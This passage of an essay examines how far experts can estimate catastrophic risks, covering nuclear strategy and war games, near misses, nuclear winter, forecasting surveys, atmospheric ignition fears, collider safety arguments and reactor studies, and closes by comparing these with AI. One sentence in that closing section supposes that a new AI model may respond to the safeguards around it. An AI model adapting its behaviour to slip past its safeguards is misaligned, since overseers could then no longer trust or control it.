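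Some of the work was excellent, and other people could check it. In the early 1950s a RAND team under Albert Wohlstetter used distances, flight times and costs to compare ways of basing American bombers, and found that a surprise attack could destroy much of the force on its overseas airfields. Enthoven's office later took the same approach to conventional forces. He told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that official comparisons listed some 175 Soviet divisions from an army of about two million men, but only 16 American divisions from an army of one million. His analysts counted men, guns and tanks instead of divisions, and found that NATO and the Warsaw Pact had about the same number of soldiers in central Europe. By his account the civilians had corrected the officers on a military question, which they could do because the Soviet army existed and intelligence services could count it.

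Strategists could not check nuclear doctrine against experience, as they could a choice of fighter aircraft. In *Military Vs. Civilian*, Enthoven (2024) replies to an officer's criticism by saying that experience proved him right to buy the F-4 instead of the F-105, and that plenty of Air Force pilots privately agreed. He also defends "controlled response", a doctrine that he and his colleagues developed for fighting a nuclear war in place of what he calls the "uncontrolled spasm response". It called for holding back part of the arsenal and sparing cities at first, to give the enemy a reason to stop. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball argued in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981) that the communications and command posts this depended on were too vulnerable, and nobody has tested either view.

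### What the bomb tests could not show

Physicists and doctors knew a great deal about single explosions. They had surveyed the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, were following the survivors' health, and had put instruments around hundreds of test explosions. They established, for example, that the distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the bomb's energy. A one-megaton bomb releases about 67 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, and the cube root of 67 is about 4, so it wrecks the same kind of building about four times as far away, over an area more than 16 times as large. No one has dropped a megaton bomb on a city, but an analyst who used this rule to estimate the damage was relying on measurements of real explosions.

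Lynn Eden argues in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that American planners calculated blast damage for decades but left out fire damage because they considered it too unpredictable, although large weapons would often burn a wider area than they knocked down. If she is right, the planners' figures were too low because their organisation had learned to calculate blast damage but not fire damage, and a reader who saw only the figures could not have known this.

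Nobody had measured how one nuclear strike leads to the next, whether a government could still give orders after losing its capital, or what a hundred burning cities would do to the climate. Strategists gave numerical estimates for such things anyway. Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) includes a table pairing death tolls with the years an economy would need to recover, from 2 million dead and one year to 160 million dead and a hundred years. An analyst could estimate the death tolls partly from the measured effects of nuclear explosions. The recovery times look just as precise, but they depended on how the survivors of an unprecedented disaster would behave.

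Sixty years later, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), written for the Pentagon, separated what was well understood from what was not in almost the same way. It said that much is known about immediate deaths and injuries, but that fires, damage in modern cities, electromagnetic pulses and climatic effects are poorly understood or hard to quantify. Analysts rely heavily on evidence of how people behaved in other catastrophes to estimate how societies would react. The report added that even Hiroshima and Nagasaki offer only limited information about a war with modern weapons.

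### Scenarios with the politics left out

Leaders often use nuclear weapons in scenarios, though none has done so since 1945. Michaels argues that this is because people who write scenarios want to know what to do once a leader has decided to use the weapons, so they take the decision for granted. A scenario may give the targets, the number of warheads and the means of delivery without explaining why the leader chose to use them. In 2015 General Khalid Kidwai, the former head of Pakistan's nuclear planning body, justified short-range nuclear weapons with a scenario in which India invades with eight or nine armoured brigades. Michaels objects that Pakistan's large conventional army could fight such a force, and that India already has good reason not to invade a hostile country of 240 million people.

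Nuclear war was hard to start in games where the players had to supply the politics themselves. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the economist Thomas Schelling ran games for American officials that began with events such as an uprising in East Germany. He later said it was extremely difficult to invent a believable path to nuclear war in which neither side did anything foolish. Carl Kaysen, who took part, recalled that the players "damped it down" no matter what new information Schelling gave them. Michaels adds that when players in other games did use nuclear weapons, the designers had often made the scenario less believable to meet their clients' demands.

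But some games have escalated. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon game, limited nuclear strikes led to an all-out exchange that killed hundreds of millions, according to the political scientist Paul Bracken in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). Each game shows how one group of people responded to one scenario, not how likely a real crisis is to escalate. Strategists who disagree can each cite a game that supports their view.

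The two alliances' scenarios also contradicted each other. American strategists argued for decades about a surprise Soviet first strike, while the usual Warsaw Pact scenario began with a NATO attack, which Western policymakers would have dismissed as absurd. After the Cold War, a retired Soviet general, Adrian Danilevich, said that his side had "mountains of plans" in theory but never considered a first strike at the political level. If he was right about the Soviets, and Western policymakers were right about NATO, specialists on both sides spent much of their careers on attacks that nobody in power was considering.

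Michaels's conclusion counts against Enthoven's retort. Nobody has fought a nuclear war, but leaders of nuclear states have been through dozens of wars and crises, from Korea and Suez to Ukraine, and anyone can study what they did. He would accept a scenario only if it explains why a leader prefers nuclear weapons to other means, what has changed since all the cases in which leaders held back, who gives the order and when, and how that person expects the world to react. A historian or a diplomat may well know more about these points than Enthoven or the general.

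When critics called his scenarios implausible, Kahn answered that he had once told colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, and it had seemed too implausible as well. Michaels replies that policy analysis has to start from how states have actually behaved. That is reasonable, but nuclear states have a short history, and an event like the war of 1914 could be missing from it because it hasn't happened yet. Michaels also assumes that nuclear use would require a conscious decision by a country's leaders in a war or crisis. The National Academies list seven kinds of scenario that could lead to nuclear war, and three of them (accidental, unauthorized and misinformed) fit that assumption badly.

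### Derrida's argument that nobody is competent

In 1984 the French philosopher Jacques Derrida drew a more radical conclusion from the lack of experience. He gave a lecture at Cornell University, later published as *No Apocalypse, Not Now*, to literary scholars who wanted to apply their discipline to the nuclear arms race. He argued that nuclear war has no precedent, because the bombs of 1945 ended a conventional war and nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other. Derrida calls such a war "fabulously textual" because people know of it only through what others have said and written about it. Governments still build weapons on the basis of this talk, and deterrence works only through what each side gets the other to believe.

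Derrida then argues that nobody can legitimately claim full competence in nuclear strategy, because it is technical, military, political and diplomatic all at once and nobody has mastered every part. Even the calculations include guesses about the opinions of other people, who may be badly informed. He concludes that the line philosophers have drawn since Plato between knowledge and mere opinion begins to blur, and that literary scholars may therefore consider themselves as competent as anyone else.

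Derrida's argument would be wrong if it covered everything nuclear. Radiation sickness doesn't depend on what anyone has written, and Derrida doesn't deny that the weapons exist or that they killed people in 1945. His argument is stronger for deterrence and escalation, where strategists reason about what other people believe. But even there, knowledge can become easier to tell from opinion over time. In 1965 an American's view of whether Moscow was considering a first strike was largely opinion. By the 1990s researchers could interview the officers who had worked on the Soviet plans. Their testimony may be self-serving, but it is evidence, and it supported some of the old opinions more than others.

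The National Academies unintentionally support Derrida on one point. They refer readers to a 2018 novel by the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis for a plausible account of how a war between the United States and North Korea might begin.

### Near misses and luck

False alarms and accidents also provide evidence that goes beyond talk. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked with the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing, and investigators later found that data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. The incident illustrates Derrida's point well, since for a few minutes a scenario looked like a real war. But the officers could tell the difference because they had instruments that did not depend on anyone's beliefs.

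On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that a handful of American missiles had been launched. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with many more. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently registered as rocket engines. Such incidents have continued since the Cold War. In March 2022, according to the National Academies, a malfunction during maintenance launched an Indian missile into Pakistan.

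Specialists disagree about how close the world has come to nuclear war. Michaels cites a review by the French analyst Bruno Tertrais, which found no evidence in past crises of any intention to use nuclear weapons. He also thinks the scare over Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that Soviet leaders supposedly mistook for preparations for an attack, looks more like a myth on close examination. However, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that luck played a part in the outcome of some nuclear crises, and that scholars and officials are overconfident about their ability to control such crises because they treat the good outcomes as the result of control.

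Anyone can call a good outcome lucky, so the claim needs a test that it could fail. One test is whether a safeguard designed for the purpose stopped the escalation. In 1979 one did, because officers could compare the warning with other sensors. In 1983 much depended on who was on duty. Luck seems to have mattered even more in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American officials considered invading Cuba without knowing that Soviet forces there had tactical nuclear weapons. During the same days, American ships harried a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Historians dispute the details, but officials in Washington could not have managed dangers they didn't know about. Pelopidas seems to be right about Cuba, at least.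 Tertrais's finding doesn't contradict him, because a captain acting alone could fire a nuclear weapon even if his government didn't intend to use one.

The people at the centre of a crisis may not know the odds either. Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, reported the president's estimate of between one in three and even. Michaels quotes Sorensen as saying that he and others would probably have put the chance above even on the Saturday night of the first week, but that at other times he would have put it well below a third. His estimates changed partly with his confidence that the president was in control, and Pelopidas distrusts that kind of confidence.

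### Who was competent to predict a nuclear winter?

In 1983 Carl Sagan, Brian Toon and three colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause freezing temperatures across much of the Northern Hemisphere. They were atmospheric and planetary scientists, some of whom had studied Martian dust storms and volcanic clouds. Strategists had planned for nuclear war for decades without paying much attention to this possibility, so knowledge of a related subject had apparently been more useful than long study of nuclear war itself.

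The climate modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider soon questioned the result, reporting in 1986 that a more detailed model gave much milder cooling. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to change the climate much. Toon and his colleagues replied that the group had modelled an area with too little to burn.

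In CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a summary of an October lecture at Stanford University's security centre, Toon lists the steps of the calculation. A researcher has to estimate which places the bombs would hit, how much fuel is there, whether it would catch fire, how much smoke would rise and how much would rain out, how the climate would respond and what would happen to crops. Military planners study targeting, fire scientists study burning cities and agronomists study crops, so anyone who presents the whole calculation has to go beyond their own field, and a critic can always point that out. Toon says that blast could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and the breakdown of society could together kill ten times as many, close to the population of the planet. So whether nuclear war is an existential risk depends largely on the part of the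 calculation that people dispute most.

Researchers could settle some of this without a war. Toon says that no one has measured the smoke from burning buildings, and that aircraft could collect better data on how high wildfire smoke rises. He complains that no federal agency has set up a research programme in forty years, although a National Academy panel recently recommended that several agencies fund such work. Toon has been part of this dispute from the beginning, but his critics could use the same measurements. The question meets one of Shanteau's conditions for good expert judgement because people can divide it into parts and study each one, which is harder to do with the question of whether a leader would retaliate after losing one city.

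### Asking the specialists more carefully

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory traces the National Academies' study to Martin Hellman, who had proposed that several scientific and engineering bodies estimate how often nuclear deterrence can be expected to fail. Congress eventually ordered a study, but only of the methods for making such an estimate. The study's committee reviewed nine methods, including game theory, models of force exchanges and the probabilistic assessment that engineers use. It concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and that for some parts of the problem, what experts tell an analyst "is often all that is available."

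The National Academies are more hopeful about smaller questions, such as which nuclear facilities to inspect and how often. They also say that comparisons between risks may be more useful to a decision-maker than absolute figures. They call it unclear whether the overall risk is rising or falling, and say only that the uncertainty has grown as technology has spread and more powers compete. This is probably the most defensible position, but it doesn't give a president an estimate of how likely a war is.

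*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) did ask experts for an estimate. The researchers, from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, describe it as the largest systematic survey of specialists on nuclear risk. The main question was how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. To qualify as an expert, a person needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The researchers wrote directly to 514 people and also advertised through professional networks. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 qualified and 110 completed the first survey. Most of the experts' affiliations were with universities and think tanks, and their most common field of study was international relations, so their backgrounds were closer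 to Enthoven's than to the general's.

| Group | People | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The 81 years without nuclear war cannot show which of these groups is nearest the truth. Estimates also varied widely around each group's median. The 75th percentile was 18.5 times the 25th among the experts and about 15 times among the superforecasters, so the superforecasters disagreed proportionally almost as much as the experts did.

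The factor-of-five difference between the two groups has no obvious explanation. Williams and colleagues also asked both groups about the strength of deterrence, the likelihood of nuclear retaliation, disarmament and the spread of nuclear energy, and found no statistically significant differences in their answers, though with 151 participants they could have missed a real one. Still, it seems possible that people with similar opinions about nuclear strategy derive very different estimates from them. If so, they could not use their knowledge of strategy to determine which estimate is right.

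Participants disagreed about whether some evidence should raise or lower their forecasts. The survey asked how they would change their forecasts if they knew a nuclear weapon would go off by accident before 2030. About half the experts and 60% of the superforecasters would raise their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, while roughly 15% of participants would lower it, because they thought the shock might prompt governments to act. Some answers were also inconsistent. The researchers dropped at least one forecast from 50 of the 151 participants, for instance because someone thought that an event would make catastrophe less likely and that its absence would too. The dropped forecasts made up less than 5% of the total, and the median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys.

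Earlier surveys offer little evidence that specialists forecast nuclear war better than other people. Williams and colleagues report one from 1997 in which eleven nuclear experts gave a median chance of 29% that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, and 23 non-experts gave 30%. In 2005, 79 specialists on proliferation and national security gave a median of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but the outcome of a single 20% forecast proves very little. The new survey allows better tests because it also asked about smaller events before 2030. The median expert put the chance of fighting between India and Pakistan that kills more than 500 people in one calendar year at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 6.5%. Once researchers can score those answers, they will at least know which group was better at predicting the conflicts that might lead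 to a nuclear war.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel to study only the effects of nuclear war, both physical and social, from the first days to the following decades. The last comparable UN study appeared in 1988. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the panel, China voted for it, and most other nuclear-armed states, including the United States, abstained. The UN disarmament office's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* describes a group of 21 scientists, chaired by Ana María Cetto, who serve in a personal capacity. Their fields include radiation, atmospheric science, agriculture, public health and economics. This range suits a subject like nuclear winter, which specialists in any one field are not competent to judge as a whole.

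People may still question the panel's independence. Its deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, is a survivor of the Nagasaki bombing. In Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, he says the members hope to influence nuclear states by showing scientifically that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". Scientists who have studied the question for forty years disagree about whether it would, and a government that would rather ignore the panel can now say the panel had decided in advance.

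On 30 April 2026 the panel took evidence from governments, scientists and campaigners at a meeting in New York, which Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes. Scientists outside the panel are working on the same subject, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects papers from a June workshop in Stockholm. As of late 2026 the panel has not yet reported. Its report, due before the General Assembly in 2027, will cover climate, radiation, health, farming and the world economy, but the panel's mandate does not include how likely a nuclear war is or how one might begin.

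## Can calculation take the place of experience?

Physicists were able to calculate whether a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire, because the answer depends only on physics. Others have since tried to calculate the risks of particle colliders and nuclear reactors, with mixed success. Nobody can calculate whether a nuclear war will start, because that depends partly on what leaders decide.

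### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough for that, the energy might heat the air next to it, which would fuse in turn, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took a train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. Wiescher and Langanke write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that the two men concluded they needed further experiments to be sure. Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at the Los Alamos laboratory, calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely.

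Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test. A fire spreads only if the burning material heats its surroundings faster than the heat escapes, so they compared those two rates. The heat would come from fusing nitrogen. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that every sufficiently hard collision would cause fusion, and that each fusion would release as much energy as the most dangerous reaction could. Energy would escape through the air as X-rays, which electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei in very hot gas. They found that, at every temperature, energy would escape faster than fusion produced it.

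*Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the figures. At lower temperatures the air loses energy thousands of times faster than it gains it. The ratio of loss to gain shrinks as the air gets hotter, but it never falls below 1.6, even at many billions of degrees. A bomb would also have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to such a temperature, because the helium nuclei produced by fusion travel about that far before losing their energy. The first bomb fell short of this by a factor of about a hundred million.

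Konopinski and his co-authors had a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". This let them reach a firm conclusion without the missing measurements, because putting an upper limit on a danger takes less knowledge than estimating it. They still conceded a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and asked for further work. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reaction, and its physicists found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Konopinski's group had assumed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, one of the physicists, Alexander Zucker, noted that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why anyone wanted the data. They therefore had no reason to prefer one answer to another.

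### Three in a million

Many people know the story as a gamble. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

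Nobody seems to have found the calculation. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the 1946 report contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". In the 1970s Bethe had said publicly that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. Kent doubts this, because Compton never corrected a story that made him look reckless with the future of humanity. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, reported in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Compton had not seen the calculations and went on worrying. The number has since changed in the retelling, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's.

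Bethe held that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was almost certainly right about the process he had examined. But anyone who had to approve the first test also had to consider the chance that Bethe and his colleagues had overlooked something. A small number like Compton's makes more sense as an estimate of that chance, though there is no evidence that he meant it that way.

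### Castle Bravo

The designers at Los Alamos overlooked something in the thermonuclear bomb they tested in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The test, called Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6.

Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6, which made up 40% of the lithium, to produce tritium for the fusion reaction, and they treated lithium-7 as inert. But the fast neutrons from the explosion split lithium-7 too, which produced much more tritium. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

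The designers of Castle Bravo had excellent training and every reason to get the answer right, and they were wrong by a factor of more than two. An error of that size would have exceeded the narrowest margin in the ignition argument, the ratio of 1.6, but it would not have mattered against the hundred-million-fold shortage of heat. Konopinski's group was looking for the worst case, so when it lacked a measurement it assumed something dangerous. The Bravo designers wanted the most likely yield, and their method did not require them to ask what would happen if lithium-7 reacted.

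### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 2000 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory began smashing gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange matter" that might convert every nucleus it touched and so destroy the planet. This could happen only if strange matter was stable, could be negatively charged, was produced in the collisions and survived being slowed down. Theorists had good arguments against most of these conditions, but nobody had seen strange matter, and their models of it disagreed.

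Physicists therefore looked for similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, many of them with far more energy than a collider can produce. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would move through the Moon so fast that it would have little chance to react, while two beams that meet head-on in a collider could leave one almost at rest. Arnon Dar and two colleagues, writing for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, instead considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in empty space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. Wit Busza and three colleagues, whom Brookhaven had consulted, used the Moon and got different limits depending on how cautious their assumptions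 were.

Kent multiplied these limits by the world's population, then about six billion.

| Basis of the limit | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

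Dar's group called its limit "safe and stringent". Kent replied that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. On ordinary principles of risk analysis, he argued, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the risk by the population.

Some of the physicists' statements about risk were wrong. Dar's group said its result meant that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as their limit allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. In the first version of their paper, Busza's group described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than the limits suggest. If the risk were at one of the stated limits, the Moon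 would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. By the rule of three, the limit would have to be three times as high to bring that chance below 5%.

Kent concludes that scientists with no training in risk analysis or public policy were deciding, by their own standards, what risk everyone else should accept. He is a physicist too, so his credentials are no better. But anyone can check his corrections, which are arithmetic, and Busza's group dropped its reassurances after he criticised them. The group then declined to say what risk would be acceptable, and relied on the theoretical arguments against strangelets. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reapprove the experiment on this revised basis.

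Kent proposes that governments agree on acceptable risk limits in advance, with the help of experts who have no stake in the experiment. British policy on nuclear waste already required efforts to keep the risk of an event that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. Applying the same limit on expected deaths to the world population gives a maximum extinction risk of about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, and Kent thinks that counting future generations could justify a much lower limit. He concedes that the true risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) may well have been zero, since the calculations gave upper limits, not estimates. But it is doubtful that any calculation could show a risk to be as low as 1 in 10¹⁵.

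### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a reader should usually believe the risk is higher, because the report gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. If X happens, it happens either with A true or with A false, so

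P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that X and A are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of X given A, written P(X|A). The same holds for "not A", which gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change that total. If the disaster did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

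| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

The correction matters only for extreme figures. It barely changes a calculated risk of 10%, but it lowers one of nearly 100%. It also applies to Bethe's "simply impossible", which sets P(X|A) to zero but doesn't change the other terms in the formula.

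The other numbers are hard to obtain. Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed in its theory, because nobody in his day knew about radioactivity. They class Castle Bravo as a failure of the model. For calculation, they cite hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases, and they suggest that risk analysts might make one mistake in every 1,000 simple calculations. Dar's argument took about 30 steps, so even one mistake in every 10,000 steps would give it a 0.3% chance of containing an error. They also cite an estimate, based on biomedical journals, that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal attracted as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

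But most errors are harmless. In 2015 Kent corrected a figure in his own paper that had been too high by a factor of two for twelve years, and the correction did not affect his argument. If "flawed" means that an argument contains any mistake, flaws are common but the risk of disaster given a flaw is small. If it means that the conclusion no longer follows, flaws are rarer but the risk given a flaw is higher. A reader who combines the frequency of flaws under the broad definition with the risk given a flaw under the narrow one will overestimate the overall risk.

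No record shows how likely a disaster is when a safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea how likely it would be for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the more powerful machine at CERN. They calculate that if 1,000 expected deaths were acceptable and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They see no justification for assuming it is that low without a further argument. Their position seems too cautious. A risk of 0.15% is high for a disaster that requires several unlikely hypotheses to be true together, and most of the reasons for doubting those hypotheses would still hold if the safety argument were wrong about cosmic rays. But this is a judgement, and people who distrust physicists' judgement will not accept it.

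The best defence against an error in one argument is a second argument that doesn't depend on it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used this approach in 2008 to assess the fear that the LHC would make a black hole that destroyed the Earth. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If that is wrong and the LHC could make stable black holes, cosmic rays have been making them too, and those with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it long ago. The danger remains only if black holes can lose their charge but cannot evaporate, which is hard to reconcile with known physics. Even then, black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs, dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

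Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument still applies if the one before it fails. But the arguments share some physics, so a mistake there could weaken several at once. As an example of a flaw that experts missed, Ord and colleagues cite RHIC, which had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case ignored the anthropic shadow. If Thomas is right that evidence from survival needs no correction for this effect, the experts had missed nothing. So specialists can disagree even about whether a safety argument contained a mistake.

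### Reactors, where the accidents came

Nuclear reactors allow a better test, because there are hundreds of them and some have melted down. The *Reactor Safety Study* was produced for the American nuclear regulator in 1975 by a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen. No commercial reactor of the kind they studied had yet melted down, so the team identified the combinations of failures that could cause a meltdown, used largely industrial records to estimate how often each pump, valve or operator would fail, and multiplied the probabilities. They concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

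Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures understates the risk when the failures can have a common cause. If each of two pumps fails 1 time in 100, both fail 1 time in 10,000, provided that the failures are independent. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 1,000. In March 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to cables that served several safety systems. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method of the Reactor Safety Study but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low.

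The following March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Chernobyl followed in 1986, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011. By then the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total. At a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation, we would expect 0.7 meltdowns in that time, but five reactors had melted down in three accidents. Even counting Fukushima as one event, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%.

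This comparison is slightly unfair to the study, which covered two American designs very different from Chernobyl's. American reactors have had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years of operation, and the study's estimate implies about a 22% chance of at least one in that time. Fukushima is harder to excuse, because its reactors closely resembled one of the two designs in the study. They failed because a tsunami flooded the backup power supplies of several reactors together, which is the kind of common cause that is easiest to leave out of a calculation.

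The study was better at identifying how accidents happen than at estimating how often. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault. A valve then stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. The study could have helped inspectors decide what to check, even if they were right to distrust its figure of 20,000 years.

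### A court without a neutral expert

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC, but neither that court nor the appeals court ruled on the physics. The Hawaii court dismissed the case because the American contribution to the project was too small to bring it under American environmental law, and in 2010 the appeals court held that the plaintiffs had shown only a speculative fear.

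In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson asks what a judge should do if asked to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) because it might create a black hole that destroys the Earth. A judge who can't follow the technical evidence usually relies on expert witnesses. But the people competent to testify about black holes at the LHC were mostly particle physicists, who had worked on the machine, hoped to use its results, or had friends and employers who did. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave almost nobody who understood the question. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't help much either, because the loss of the Earth is so large that almost any probability above zero could justify an injunction.

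Johnson suggests that the judge examine what a non-physicist can assess: how settled the theory is, how carefully the people involved have worked, whether they have been too ready to believe one another, and what pressures they are under. He notes that the case for the LHC's safety had changed. Physicists had thought that the collider could not make black holes. When newer theories suggested in 2001 that it might, physicists argued that the black holes would evaporate, which nobody has observed, and later added an argument based on white dwarfs. A judge can use this history as some evidence about P(not A) without assessing the physics.

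This evidence is ambiguous, though. Physicists who replace a weak argument with a stronger one are doing what critics ask of them, and their conclusion never changed. A judge who looks for self-interest will also find it in every field, since people rarely spend their careers on work they think should stop. Johnson's questions would probably be most useful for identifying cases that deserve an outside review. Ord and colleagues recommend something similar, in which one team assesses the risk and another tries to show that the danger is real.

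### What AI lacks

Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, recently compared the race to build AI with the Manhattan Project. He wrote that the project's scientists thought the bomb might ignite the atmosphere but tested it anyway, and he fears that competition with China will lead AI developers to take similar risks. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* says the scientists had ruled this out before the test. If so, AI developers are in a worse position than Zhao's comparison implies.

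Teller could name the reaction he feared, and known laws determined how much energy it could release and how fast that energy would escape. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, nobody has a comparable theory of AI. There is also no natural record to consult, like the billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. Engineers can count how often a valve sticks and use the figure for the next reactor, but a new AI model may behave differently from the last one and, unlike a valve, may respond to the safeguards around it. The court's problem also remains, because many of the people with the best knowledge of the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them.

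Nobody has an argument about AI that yields a tiny P(X|A) and has survived the kind of checking that the ignition argument went through. For AI, there is therefore no calculated risk to correct for the chance of a flawed argument, as there is for colliders.

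## Who is treated as an expert on existential risk?

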